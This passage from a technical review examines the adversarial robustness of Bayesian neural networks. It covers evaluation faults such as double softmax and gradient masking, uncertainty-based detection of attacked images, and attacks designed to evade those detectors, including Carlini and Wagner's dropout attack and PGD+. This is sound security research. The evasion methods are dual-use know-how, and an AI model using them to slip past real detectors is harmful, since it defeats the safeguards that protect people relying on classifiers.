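|---|---|---|
| HMC, FGSM | 96.0% | 11.62% |
| HMC, PGD | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational inference, FGSM | 93.6% | 51.45% |
| Variational inference, PGD | 93.8% | 0.07% |

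The re-evaluated networks classified unattacked images well, with 95.89% accuracy for HMC and 97.35% for variational inference.

The networks produced logits so large that rounding made the gradients zero. Suppose the true class has a logit of 120 and the other nine classes have logits of 0. The softmax should give each of the nine a probability of about 10⁻⁵², but single-precision arithmetic cannot represent a number that small and rounds it to zero. This makes the true class's probability exactly 1 and the gradient exactly 0.

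The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original image unchanged. This would explain how random noise could do more damage than an attack. Feng and colleagues fixed the problem by dividing the logits by 100 while crafting each image. They then tested the image on the original network. In the example, the true class's logit becomes 1.2 and its probability 0.27, which leaves a usable gradient.

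*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes the same fault in ordinary networks trained on images from voting ballots. The networks' probabilities were often exactly 1 and 0, and the gradients were zero because of the limits of floating-point arithmetic. Computing the loss from the logits in a different way overcame the problem.

Standard attack software is designed for networks that output logits, so its loss function begins with a softmax. A BNN has to apply the softmax before averaging its draws, so it outputs probabilities, and the standard loss then applies a second softmax to them.

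With ten classes, the second softmax keeps the true class's probability between 0.085 and 0.232, however confident the network is. The table shows the effect when one rival class has all the remaining probability. The slope is how fast the loss rises as the true class's logit falls relative to the rival's, for a single draw.

| True class's probability | After a second softmax | Correct slope | Slope with two softmaxes |
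|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.230 | 0.010 | 0.0085 |
| 0.50 | 0.146 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 0.086 | 0.99 | 0.011 |

The bottom row changes most. When the network is already wrong, the correct loss has a steep slope that pushes the image further into the wrong class. The second softmax makes this slope almost 90 times smaller.

Under an L∞ budget, FGSM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so a smaller gradient alone would not stop them. But the second softmax also changes how much each class contributes to the gradient, which can reverse the sign at some pixels. Feng and colleagues found this fault in all the earlier code they examined, including the code for Smith and Gal's detection study.

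Both papers defined their attacks by averaging the draws' gradients instead of their predictions. As the earlier two-draw example showed, this gives too little weight to the draws that still classify the image correctly. Large logits make the problem worse, because those draws' gradients can then round to zero.

The before-and-after figures don't isolate the effect of these corrections. Feng and colleagues' appendix describes the corrected attack as using a budget of 0.3, three times the original, and 40 steps instead of 15. They also corrected the faults at the same time, so the results don't show how much each one mattered.

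Feng and colleagues found the double softmax and the averaged gradients in the code for *Bayesian Inference with Certifiable Adversarial Robustness*, a 2021 paper by Wicker and colleagues on training robust BNNs. Under the faulty attack, an HMC network kept 40% accuracy on FashionMNIST at a budget of 0.1. Feng and colleagues report an accuracy of around 6% under a correct attack at the same budget.

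### A single draw and an enormous step

In *Robust Bayesian Neural Networks by Spectral Expectation Bound Regularization*, Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2021) added a training penalty that they expected to make BNNs more robust. Feng and colleagues found two further faults in the code used to test the penalty.

The attack computed each gradient using one random draw of the network's weights, while the network's prediction averaged over many draws. The corrected attack averaged the predictions of 20 draws before computing the loss.

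The other fault was PGD's step size, which Feng and colleagues give as 10,000, although the code they reproduce has 100,000. Either value is far larger than the budget. PGD returns every pixel to its allowed range after each step, so a step this large moves each pixel with a nonzero gradient to one end of that range. The attack can jump between the two ends but cannot make small adjustments. Feng and colleagues reduced the step to a tenth of the budget.

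They compared the original and corrected attacks on MNIST at the same budgets, with 15 steps of PGD:

| Budget and attack | Original attack | Corrected attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0.16, FGSM | 44.23% | 24.04% |
| 0.16, PGD | 11.38% | 4.22% |
| 0.3, FGSM | 25.30% | 8.63% |
| 0.3, PGD | 3.64% | 0.04% |

The faults clearly weakened the attacks, especially FGSM. But even the faulty PGD attack cut accuracy to 11.38% at the smaller budget, which is close to guessing.

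### The theorem after the corrections

Feng and colleagues agree that the theorem's reasoning is correct in the limit of infinite data and object only to the experiments offered in its support. Their own HMC network failed under PGD, but it had about 100,000 parameters, so its failure does not contradict a theorem about infinitely wide networks.

The original researchers do not appear to have published a reply. The February 2024 revision of Bortolussi and colleagues' paper doesn't mention the re-evaluation and still averages gradients, but its accuracy figures are much lower than those from 2020. At a budget of 0.1 on MNIST, PGD left the variational network with 50.8% accuracy, down from 93.8% in the earlier paper. The HMC network kept 86.4% and an ordinary network 33.4%. These networks had a single hidden layer, so the change may come partly from the architecture.

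The HMC result is the best remaining evidence that a BNN can withstand gradient attacks at this budget, but it needs to be repeated with an attack on the averaged prediction. Feng and colleagues' tests at smaller budgets showed no clear Bayesian advantage. Robust accuracy in those tests varied widely with the random seed and training settings, so comparing a single pair of networks could easily mislead. In a doctoral thesis that Feng and colleagues cite, Blaas (2021) also compared HMC with ordinary networks on MNIST and FashionMNIST and found no difference in robustness.

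The role of the prior is also unsettled. The theorem requires a prior that barely constrains the weights. According to Feng and colleagues, Blaas and Roberts (2021) found that a narrow prior made variational networks more robust but left them unable to fit the data, while a wide prior had the opposite effect.

Arnstad, Rønneberg and Storvik (2026), in *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks*, also found that the prior matters. When they ran FGSM on numerical measurements of breast tumours, 76% of outcomes were safe with one of their new priors and 58% with a Gaussian prior. However, they attacked 100 posterior samples one at a time, so their result concerns the robustness of individual samples and cannot show whether averaging over them cancels the gradient.

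Newer theory has moved towards changing the posterior. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) forms the posterior using the loss on attacked inputs instead of the usual loss. In its experiments, this posterior was consistently more robust than the classical one. The analysis is mostly limited to linear regression, where ordinary Bayesian averaging left room for improvement.

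### How to tell a robust network from a failed attack

The broader problem is gradient masking, in which the gradients don't help an attacker find nearby images that fool the network, even though such images exist. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a major machine-learning conference and found that seven depended on a form of it. They broke six of these completely and one partially. One cause they identified was attacking a randomised network through a single random draw.

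They also listed signs that an attack is failing, and two of them appear in Carbone and colleagues' results. In three of the four tests, random changes found adversarial images that a gradient attack missed, which should not happen if the gradient attack is working. PGD should do at least as much damage as a single FGSM step, but it did less in three of the four tests. After Feng and colleagues' corrections, PGD was again the stronger attack on both MNIST networks.

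Feng and colleagues first recommend using the loss of the averaged prediction and checking that the code applies the softmax only once. Several further checks can expose a masked gradient.

At every step, an evaluator can record the gradient's size and the share of images for which it is exactly zero. A small gradient may still have useful signs, but one that is exactly zero across the whole image gives FGSM and PGD no direction to follow and usually indicates a numerical problem.

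Another check is to raise the budget until the network fails. A budget of 0.5 is enough to turn every image into the same grey square, so no network should score above about 11% on MNIST, the share of images that show the most common digit. If a network still has 60% accuracy under PGD at that budget, the attack has missed adversarial examples that exist.

If the BNN still looks robust, Feng and colleagues recommend fixing one or more draws of the weights and attacking each as an ordinary network. PGD normally defeats an ordinary network without special training, so if it fails here, the cause is probably a coding or numerical error. If it succeeds, the evaluator can test the resulting images on the full BNN. Any that the BNN misclassifies are adversarial images that the attack on the average missed.

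The comparison with a black-box attack works for a similar reason. A white-box attacker can also use a surrogate, so the best white-box attack is at least as strong as the best black-box attack. Suppose a BNN keeps 90% accuracy under PGD but only 60% under a transfer attack with the same budget. Its robust accuracy is then at most 60%, and PGD must have missed adversarial images for at least 30% of the test set.

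*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) adds that gradient masking and real robustness can occur together. High accuracy under white-box attack with low accuracy under black-box attack strongly suggests masking, while high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy suggests both. The comparison is less informative when the black-box attack does worse than the white-box attack, because the surrogate model may have been a poor match for the target.

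A network can pass these tests and still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) studied defences that inject random noise into a network. It warned that researchers had begun to treat checking for five common signs of masking as sufficient, although the signs do not cover every case.

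## Does uncertainty detect attacks that aim only at a wrong label?

An uncertainty check ought to work best against an attacker who wants only a wrong label and ignores uncertainty. In most early experiments with a single gradient step, BNNs became more uncertain under such an attack. But with 40 steps, most of the BNNs that Feng and colleagues tested were more certain about attacked images than about normal ones.

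### Cats and dogs

Smith and Gal used photographs of cats and dogs to test images more realistic than handwritten digits. They started with a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and replaced its last layer with a dropout layer and a new output layer. Dropout acted only on this final part, while the convolutional layers kept fixed weights. Each prediction averaged 20 dropout draws.

They attacked the network with FGSM, I-FGSM and the momentum iterative method, changing each pixel by at most 5 or 10 on a scale from 0 to 255. The detector had to separate the attacked images from a mix of normal test images and test images with added Gaussian noise. Including noisy images was sensible because Rawat and colleagues had found that noise also raises uncertainty.

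The table gives the AUROC for each measure, where 0.5 is chance. The last column is the share of images whose label the attack changed.

| Attack and largest pixel change | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Labels changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 5 | 0.43 | 0.56 | 56% |
| FGSM, 10 | 0.48 | 0.53 | 55% |
| I-FGSM, 5 | 0.07 | 0.73 | 90% |
| I-FGSM, 10 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 92% |
| Momentum iterative, 5 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 92% |
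| Momentum iterative, 10 | 0.05 | 0.66 | 91% |

Smith and Gal concluded that only mutual information was useful for detection, and its usefulness depended on the attack. When they counted only attacks that changed the label, its detection score stayed at about 0.73 for I-FGSM with a limit of 5 but fell to 0.50 for FGSM.

The AUROC of 0.07 for entropy means that an attacked image nearly always had lower entropy than an unattacked one. Smith and Gal thought that the dataset contained many photographs that were ambiguous to the network, which would give normal images high entropy. Rejecting low-entropy images instead would give an AUROC of 0.93, but it would also reject the normal images that the network classifies most confidently, and an attacker could avoid rejection by stopping as soon as the label changed.

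They did not claim that dropout alone was a convincing defence, and noted that attacks on their network still succeeded with changes too small for a person to see. They blamed dropout's crude approximation of the posterior, which makes uncertainty too low, and hoped that better approximations would help. They couldn't fully explain why FGSM images were so hard to detect, but suspected it was related to that attack's low success rate.

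I-FGSM with a limit of 5 changed 90% of labels when dropout was on at prediction time and 76% when it was off, which doesn't fit their conclusion that dropout networks are harder to attack than deterministic ones. The network was also less accurate on normal images with dropout on, so its labels may have been easier to change.

### Two faults in the detection test

Feng and colleagues examined the code for this experiment and found two faults in how it handled the images. One involved batch normalisation, a type of layer that rescales the values passing through a network. During training, the layer uses the average and spread of the current batch of images. At prediction time it should use fixed values stored from training, but Smith and Gal's code left it in training mode and processed the normal, noisy and attacked images in separate batches. Each image's uncertainty therefore depended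 on other images from the same group. The detector may have picked up differences between the batches, which it could not do in practice because the images would not arrive already sorted.

The other fault was that the code clipped the noisy images to the range from 0 to 1, although their pixels were on a scale from 0 to 255. This destroyed most of the picture and made the noisy images very similar to one another, with very low mutual information. The detector correctly accepted them, but only because they were nearly blank.

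This fault alone could produce a good score. Suppose that half of the unattacked images were noisy and had lower mutual information than any attacked image, and that the detector could not tell attacked images from normal ones at all. Its AUROC would be

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

That is about what Smith and Gal reported for I-FGSM. Their FGSM scores were lower, so the actual results were less simple, but an AUROC of 0.73 in this test is weak evidence that mutual information can detect attacks.

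The code also applied the softmax twice, as in the other studies that Feng and colleagues checked. This probably mattered less here, because FGSM and I-FGSM use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel. With only two classes, lowering the true class's probability always raises the loss, so each pixel's sign is the same whether the code applies one softmax or two.

After correcting the code, Feng and colleagues attacked the network with 10 and 40 steps of PGD at a limit of 10/255. Accuracy on the accepted images stayed flat or fell as the detector rejected more images, so the detector was no better than random rejection. Mutual information did no better than predictive entropy. Feng and colleagues measured selective accuracy rather than AUROC, so there is no corrected AUROC to compare directly with 0.73.

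### A test on half normal and half attacked images

Feng and colleagues then ran their own detection test on the networks they had attacked with FGSM and 40-step PGD. They measured average selective accuracy on test sets of half normal and half attacked images, rejecting images with the highest predictive entropy first.

The average is hard to interpret without knowing what random rejection would score. Let A be the accuracy on the whole mixed set before any rejection. Random rejection leaves accuracy at A, so the average is also A. The best possible detector rejects every misclassified image first. Accuracy on the rest is then A/(1 − r) at rejection rate r, until it reaches 1 at r = 1 − A. The worst possible detector rejects every correctly classified image first. Averaging over all rejection rates gives

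best = A(1 − ln A)

worst = A + (1 − A) ln(1 − A)

If the network gets every normal image right and every attacked one wrong, A is 0.5, and these formulas give the limits of 84.7% and 15.3% mentioned earlier. None of the averages that Feng and colleagues report is below 15.1%, which fits these limits better than their straight-line minimum of 12.5%.

Under FGSM, the networks still classify some attacked images correctly, so A is above 50%, and the chance score and the best possible score are both higher. For HMC on MNIST, accuracy was 99.26% on normal images and 21.44% on FGSM images, which makes A 60.4% and the best possible average 90.8%. The table gives these reference points for each network, calculated from its accuracy.

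| Dataset and network | FGSM, chance | FGSM, measured | FGSM, best possible | PGD, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, HMC | 60.4% | 86.67% | 90.8% | 63.16% |
| MNIST, dropout | 54.8% | 83.33% | 87.8% | 24.58% |
| MNIST, Bayes by Backprop | 50.9% | 74.98% | 85.3% | 35.28% |
| MNIST, function-space inference | 70.6% | 88.53% | 95.2% | 38.79% |
| CIFAR-10, dropout | 60.3% | 76.97% | 90.8% | 22.85% |
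| CIFAR-10, Bayes by Backprop | 66.0% | 82.38% | 93.4% | 19.78% |
| CIFAR-10, function-space inference | 68.7% | 85.16% | 94.5% | 20.82% |

Under PGD, chance is between 49% and 50% in every row, and the best possible score is between 84% and 85%.

Uncertainty was informative under FGSM for every network. On MNIST, HMC and dropout covered about 86% of the distance from chance to the best possible score. Function-space inference had the highest average but covered only 73% of that distance. Its average was high partly because it still classified 42% of the attacked images correctly, so the raw averages are misleading about which network had the most useful uncertainty.

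PGD reversed the result for all but one of these networks, even though the attack did not target uncertainty. The averages on CIFAR-10 were only about 4 to 8 points above the worst possible score. A detector this far below chance is harmful because it mostly rejects normal images and keeps attacked ones.

HMC on MNIST is the exception. Its score of 63.16% is well below its FGSM score but clearly above chance, and about 38% of the way to the best possible score. Feng and colleagues describe all the methods as failing and coming close to the minimum, which is too harsh for this result. On FashionMNIST, however, HMC averaged 47.73% under PGD, slightly below chance (49.5%), while the other three BNNs averaged 31% to 32%. A better approximation of the posterior may therefore help detection somewhat, but the HMC network was small and nobody has repeated this test on a larger one.

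### Why more steps can lower the uncertainty

A likely explanation is that uncertainty rises and then falls as an attack pushes an image from one class into another. Near the class boundary, some weight samples still predict the true class while others predict the wrong one. Further past the boundary, they all predict the wrong class.

In a two-class example with three draws, each draw gives the true class a logit 4 higher than the wrong class on the original image. Each unit of the attack's progress lowers this lead by 2 in the first draw, 4 in the second and 6 in the third. A draw predicts the wrong class once its lead is negative.

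| Progress | Leads of the three draws | Average probability of the true class | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4, 4, 4 | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 2, 0, −2 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0, −4, −8 | 0.17 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| 4 | −4, −12, −20 | 0.006 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

At a progress of 2, the network misclassifies the image but is still visibly uncertain, so a detector could catch it. At a progress of 4, the network's entropy is lower than on the original image.

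Progress here means the change in the draws' scores, not the distance between the images. FGSM uses the whole budget in its single step, so it often changes the pixels more than PGD does, but PGD corrects its direction as it goes. PGD also continues after the label has changed, because the loss on the true label keeps rising as the network becomes more confident in the wrong class. Uncertainty falls as a side effect.

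Feng and colleagues' measurements fit this account. They found that PGD pushed uncertainty below its level on normal images, but FGSM did not. They also averaged the negative logarithm of the true class's probability over the accepted images. For the dropout network on CIFAR-10, this was 2.67 under FGSM and 10.64 under PGD. These correspond to typical probabilities of about 7% and 0.002%, so after PGD the network gave the true class almost no probability on many of the images that passed the check. For HMC on MNIST, the PGD value was 4.06, or about 1.7%, compared with 7.48 to 10.42 for the other BNNs. HMC's draws may vary enough that PGD had more trouble finding images on which they all agreed.

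Smith and Gal had already found regions where a dropout network's draws agree without good reason. They used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them, to map MNIST onto a two-dimensional plane. They then turned points across the plane back into images and measured the dropout network's uncertainty on each. Its uncertainty was reasonable near the training digits, but farther away there were "holes" where it confidently classified meaningless shapes, including one it labeled a 2. They suggested that attacks could exploit these holes.

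This helps to reconcile the early positive results with the later failures. Rawat and colleagues used one FGSM step, which usually leaves the image in the uncertain region. Li and Gal used 40 steps, but their dropout networks took many steps to fool and were still fairly uncertain at the end, as expected if the attack had not yet gone far past the boundary. The number of steps is therefore only a rough guide to how far an attack goes. A single step can sometimes go far enough, which may be why every method was overconfident under FGSM in a 2017 test on five CIFAR-10 classes.

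Smith and Gal's mutual information scores seem to contradict this explanation, because mutual information detected the iterated attacks better than it detected FGSM. Their entropy scores fit it well, falling from above 0.4 under FGSM to below 0.1 under the iterated attacks. But the test had faults, and the difference between the two measures disappeared in the corrected version, so the mutual information scores are a poor reason to reject the explanation.

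### Radar images

Some newer studies still report that uncertainty rises under attack. In the most encouraging one, *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) tested three convolutional BNNs on radar images of military vehicles. The networks were trained with variational inference and sorted the vehicles into ten classes with 97% to 98% accuracy before any attack.

An attacker usually can't edit the pixels of a radar image, but can change how a vehicle reflects radar waves by attaching objects to it. *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* (Ye, Kannan and colleagues, 2023) developed such an attack. It places one to three simulated reflectors on the vehicle and uses the classifier's gradients to choose their position, size, brightness and other properties. One reflector cut accuracy to between 38% and 48%, and three cut it to between 8% and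 17%.

For each number of reflectors, the researchers tested how well mutual information distinguished 500 attacked images from 500 normal ones. The AUROC was close to 0.9 in all nine combinations of network and attack. At a false-positive rate of 10%, the detector caught 66% to 86% of attacked images, and at 20% it caught 81% to 92%.

These samples are reasonably large, and the result held across three networks. But this attack was probably easier to detect because its three reflectors give the attacker only 21 numbers to adjust, whereas a pixel attack on the same image could change 7,744 pixels. With so few options, the attacker may be unable to find an image on which all the draws agree on the wrong class.

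The attack also stops early. In the 2023 version, it ends once the reflectors are on the vehicle and the true class's probability is low, for example below 10%. When that probability is exactly 10%, the predictive entropy of a ten-class network is at least 0.33 nats, so the draws can still disagree considerably. If the attack continued until the probability fell to 0.1%, the entropy could be as low as 0.008 nats. Running the same attack for longer would be an easy way to test whether detection depends on the stopping rule.

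The 2024 paper also does not specify whether the classifier gradients needed for the attack came from the BNN or from an ordinary network with the same architecture. If they came from the ordinary network, the results measure detection of images transferred from another model. The defender had an advantage because the researchers set each threshold using 50 normal images and 50 examples of the same attack that the detector would face.

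### One landmine image

There is much less evidence from landmine images. In *Uncertainty Quantification in Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout*, Lekhak, Ientilucci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 to recognise grenades, landmines, projectiles and rockets in simulated images. They measured uncertainty as the variance across 100 dropout passes per prediction.

The attack results come from a single image of a grenade. Its variance was 0.222 before the attack. FGSM raised it to between 0.278 and 0.555, depending on the budget. PGD raised it to 2.454 with a budget of 0.02 and to 5.614 with a budget of 0.03. All of these attacks changed the label. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and warned that variance might not rise in the same way under other attacks.

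The PGD values are too large to be variances of probabilities. A number between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, and the variances of four class probabilities add up to at most 0.75. The researchers probably measured the variance of the raw scores before the softmax, which can increase while the prediction becomes more confident. Suppose the wrong class leads by 5 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and the attack doubles every value entering the last layer. The average lead becomes 10 with a standard deviation of 2, so the variance is four times as large. But a draw two standard deviations below the average now has a lead of 6 instead of 3, and gives the wrong class a higher probability. To raise the variance from 0.222 to 5.614, the values entering the last layer would only have to become about five times as large.

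A defender would also have trouble setting a threshold. One noisy training image that the network classified correctly had a variance of 0.839, higher than that of any FGSM version of the grenade. Any threshold low enough to catch those versions would also flag the harmless image. It is unclear whether dropout was on when Lekhak and colleagues computed the gradients for the attacks.

### Lower entropy in CLIP

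In *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP*, Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found the opposite effect in a much broader test. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a written description of each class, so it can handle classes it wasn't specifically trained to recognise. They tested it on 16 image datasets, including CIFAR-10, ImageNet and sets of flowers, cars and satellite images. The attacker had full access to the network and ran three strong attacks, including 100-step PGD, with an L∞ budget of only 1/255.

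CLIP's average accuracy was 64% before the attacks and below 5% after each one. All three attacks also lowered its predictive entropy on most of the datasets, though none was designed to. A detector that rejected high-entropy images would therefore tend to reject normal images before attacked ones, as with Feng and colleagues' BNNs under PGD.

CLIP isn't a BNN, so its mutual information is always zero and this result can't show whether different draws of the weights would have disagreed. Its predictions on many normal images are also fairly uncertain, which leaves more room for entropy to fall than on MNIST. Still, the study covers far more kinds of image than the radar and landmine experiments and shows that the drop in entropy is not specific to small networks or to one attack.

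These studies differ roughly as the boundary explanation predicts. Entropy fell when Lu and colleagues let the attacker adjust every pixel for 100 steps. Uncertainty rose in the radar test, where the attacker had few options and probably stopped soon after the label changed. The landmine result could fit the explanation or contradict it, because the variance of raw scores does not show how confident the network was.

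### How many alarms would be real

When attacks are rare, most alarms are false even if the false-positive rate is much lower than the 5% in the earlier example. Suppose 1 image in 1,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 90% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 1%. Out of 100,000 images, it flags 90 attacked images and 999 normal ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

The radar detector performed much worse. Based on its best result at a 10% false-positive rate, it would flag 86 attacked images and 9,990 normal ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real. Such a detector may be acceptable if attacks are common or a person already checks each image, but not for a system that automatically processes many ordinary images.

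At the same attack rate, a detector that catches 90% of attacks would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09% for half of its alarms to be real. Only about 9 in 10,000 normal images should exceed the threshold, so setting it that precisely takes many normal images, and Ye and colleagues used only 50 to set each of theirs.

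## Does uncertainty still detect an attacker who aims at it?

Researchers who attack the uncertainty check itself have found confidently misclassified images for most of the BNNs tested, usually within standard budgets. The main exception is a small HMC network on MNIST, but attacks on images from outside its training classes still lowered its entropy.

### A dropout detector and three attackers

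Feinman, Curtin and colleagues proposed one of the first detectors based on BNN uncertainty in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017). It makes L Monte Carlo dropout passes on each image, computes the variance of each class's probability across the passes, and adds up the variances:

U(x) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖pₗ‖² − ‖(1/L) Σₗ pₗ‖²

Here pₗ is the list of class probabilities from pass l. If every pass gives the same probabilities, U is zero.

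Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested this detector with 30 passes and a rejection threshold of τ = 0.02. On MNIST, it detected 96% of images made with two simple attacks, one of them FGSM, with a false-positive rate below 1%. They then tested it against three attackers who knew different amounts about it.

The first attacker used a stronger attack but did not know that the detector existed. This attack, which Carlini and Wagner had developed earlier, looks for the smallest L2 change that produces a chosen wrong label t. It minimises

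‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′), where ℓ(x′) = max(maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ − Zₜ, −κ)

The Z values are logits, and c sets the balance between a small change and a wrong label. The loss stops falling once class t leads every other class by κ, so with κ = 0, moving an image further past the class boundary doesn't reduce the loss. The detector caught 75% of these images on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10. That fits the earlier explanation that draws often disagree about images just past the boundary.

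The second attacker knew the network's weights and the detector, but not which units dropout would switch off. Carlini and Wagner first treated "detected" as an extra class and attacked the combined system, but the detector still caught 60% of the images. They traced the failure to the loss function. U depends on probabilities, which vary over several orders of magnitude, so no single value of c worked throughout the attack.

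Their next version left out U. They fixed K random dropout patterns, which gave them K ordinary networks, and minimised the sum of the K losses. If all K networks predict class t, a network with a new dropout pattern will probably predict it too, and the variance will be low. This attack succeeded 98% of the time.

Averaging the draws' losses can be a poor way to attack the label, as in the earlier two-draw example, but it works better here because each loss is capped. A network that already predicts class t by the required margin contributes no gradient, so the attack concentrates on the networks that do not yet meet that margin.

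The third attacker did not have the target's weights, so it trained a similar network on different images as a surrogate. The table gives the MNIST results.

| Attacker | Result | Average L2 change |
|---|---|---|
| Unaware of the detector | 75% detected | 2.05 |
| Has the weights | 98% succeed | 3.68 |
| Lacks the weights | 90% succeed | 3.68 |
| Lacks the weights, makes a larger change | 98% succeed | 4.23 |

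An attacker without access to the weights needed only 15% more distortion than one with full access. Carlini and Wagner saw this small gap as a success for the defense, because it had made the full-access attack nearly as hard as a transfer attack. An attacker who cannot predict the dropout pattern has to fool many networks at once.

However, the detector may not have made transfer attacks any harder. In another test, the same researchers needed an L2 change of 5.1 to reach 98% success when transferring images between undefended MNIST networks. They needed a smaller change, 4.23, against the dropout detector, probably because attacking many dropout patterns produces images that transfer better.

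On CIFAR-10, an attacker with full access needed an L2 change of 1.1 to evade the dropout detector, about five times the change needed to attack the undefended network. Spread evenly, that is about 5/255 per pixel value, and people could not see it. Carlini and Wagner still considered dropout the most effective of the ten detectors they studied and the only one they had not completely broken.

### Wrong first, then certain

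PGD+, an attack by Feng and colleagues, handles the two aims one after the other. The first 40 steps raise the loss on the label that the BNN originally predicted, so the attacker does not need to know the true label. The next 40 start from the resulting image and lower the BNN's predictive entropy. The budget limits the total change from the original image across both stages. The researchers found this more effective than using all 80 steps on the label alone or on a weighted sum of the two aims.

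The table compares PGD and PGD+ in the detection test described earlier. Scores are average selective accuracy, where chance is about 50% and the worst possible score is about 15%.

| Network | MNIST, PGD | MNIST, PGD+ | Fashion, PGD | Fashion, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, PGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.16% | 60.16% | 47.73% | 41.30% | – | – |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 24.58% | 27.33% | 31.92% | 28.89% | 22.85% | 19.73% |
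| Bayes by Backprop | 35.28% | 20.28% | 30.68% | 24.92% | 19.78% | 19.89% |
| Function-space inference | 38.79% | 17.52% | 30.94% | 24.17% | 20.82% | 20.09% |

The second stage did the most damage to function-space inference on MNIST. On the images that passed the check, the typical probability of the true class fell from about 0.06% to 0.003%. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD had already brought the scores close to the minimum, so the second stage could lower them little further.

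Dropout's score on MNIST rose slightly, but the difference is not much larger than the reported margins of error. The rise could also be real, because the second stage ignores the label, and lowering the entropy of an image close to the boundary can push it back into the true class.

HMC's score on MNIST barely moved and stayed above chance, which is the best result for Bayesian uncertainty against an attacker who targets it. There are two reasons for caution. First, Feng and colleagues trained HMC on only 10,000 images to save memory. If the other networks had the full training set of 60,000, HMC's posterior may have been wider because it had less data. Second, PGD+ lowers the entropy of the average prediction, whereas the successful attack on the dropout detector pushed each draw towards the same wrong class. Nobody seems to have tried the dropout attack's loss on an HMC network.

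HMC did worse in another of their tests, which included images from outside the training classes. They gave the MNIST networks an equal mix of digits and FashionMNIST clothing. Without an attack, rejecting high-entropy images gave average selective accuracies of about 84%, close to the best possible score. They then attacked only the clothing images, using PGD to lower their entropy. HMC's score fell to 47.16%, slightly below chance, and the other three BNNs scored between 15% and 20%.

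This attack is easier because the clothing has no correct digit label, so the attacker can push each image towards whichever digit is easiest to reach. But it shows that gradients can lower an HMC network's entropy. On CIFAR-10, with photographs of street numbers as the foreign images, PGD reduced all three BNNs to about 15.3%, almost exactly the minimum. A single FGSM step left them at 73% to 78%, so a test using only FGSM would have missed the problem.

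In *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification*, Ledda, Angioni and colleagues (2023) measured how uncertainty changes during an attack. They attacked dropout networks on CIFAR-10, along with ensembles of five separately trained networks. When the attack aimed at a wrong class, uncertainty first rose and then fell, as in the earlier three-draw example. When it pushed the image further into the class the network already preferred, uncertainty fell from the start.

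The second kind of attack helps an attacker when the network already misclassifies an image and only its uncertainty would warn the user. At a budget of 8/255, attacks reduced the variance to around 10⁻⁴ in dropout networks and 10⁻⁶ in ensembles.

### Confident errors from a surrogate

An attacker without access to the BNN can look for low-uncertainty errors on another Bayesian model. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, set this up as an optimisation problem:

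minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to confidence(x + δ) > 0.95 and uncertainty(x + δ) ≤ uncertainty(x)

The first condition requires high confidence in the wrong class. The second requires the attacked image to look no more uncertain than the original.

A BNN's uncertainty can change abruptly from one image to the next, which makes the problem hard to solve directly. Grosse and colleagues therefore solved it on a Gaussian process classifier, which behaves more smoothly, and passed the results to a BNN. They used five two-class tasks: recognising spam email, telling 1s from 9s and 3s from 8s in MNIST, and telling trousers from ankle boots and sandals from sneakers in FashionMNIST. The Gaussian process classifier learned from only 750 examples.

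On the surrogate, the attack always produced a wrong label with low uncertainty, although confidence often ended just below the target, at about 0.948. Requiring low uncertainty barely increased the perturbation. The average per pixel rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3s and 8s and stayed at 0.053 for 1s and 9s.

The BNN also misclassified many of these examples, often with high confidence and low uncertainty. It classified some of the others correctly but with low confidence, so a detector could have rejected these correct answers and accepted the confident errors. The researchers showed these results as histograms without percentages, so it is unclear how often the BNN was both wrong and confident, or how many examples would have passed a detector with a fixed threshold.

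For comparison, they crafted images on an ordinary network with Carlini and Wagner's attack. The BNN was usually uncertain when it misclassified those. The two attacks differed in target confidence as well as surrogate, so this is only weak evidence that the attacker needs a Bayesian surrogate. The Gaussian process attack required a probability of 95% for the wrong class, while the comparison attack used κ = 0.7, which with two classes requires only about 67%. A fairer test would require the same confidence on both surrogates.

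*Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) attacked dropout networks on ImageNet without changing their predicted labels. The attack takes one step along the sign of the gradient of a surrogate model's confidence, lowering confidence if the target has classified the image correctly and raising it if the target is wrong. If the step changes the target's predicted label, the attacker halves the step and tries again, up to 15 times.

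The surrogate was an ensemble of ten ordinary ResNet-50 networks with no dropout. The table gives the error rate on accepted images, averaged over all rejection rates, for two targets that used 30 dropout passes per prediction. Pixel values range from 0 to 1.

| Largest allowed change | MobileNetV2 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| 0.0005 | 10.4% | 9.5% |
| 0.005 | 21.3% | 18.9% |
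| 0.05 | 27.5% | 26.1% |
| Random rejection, for comparison | 28.2% | 26.8% |

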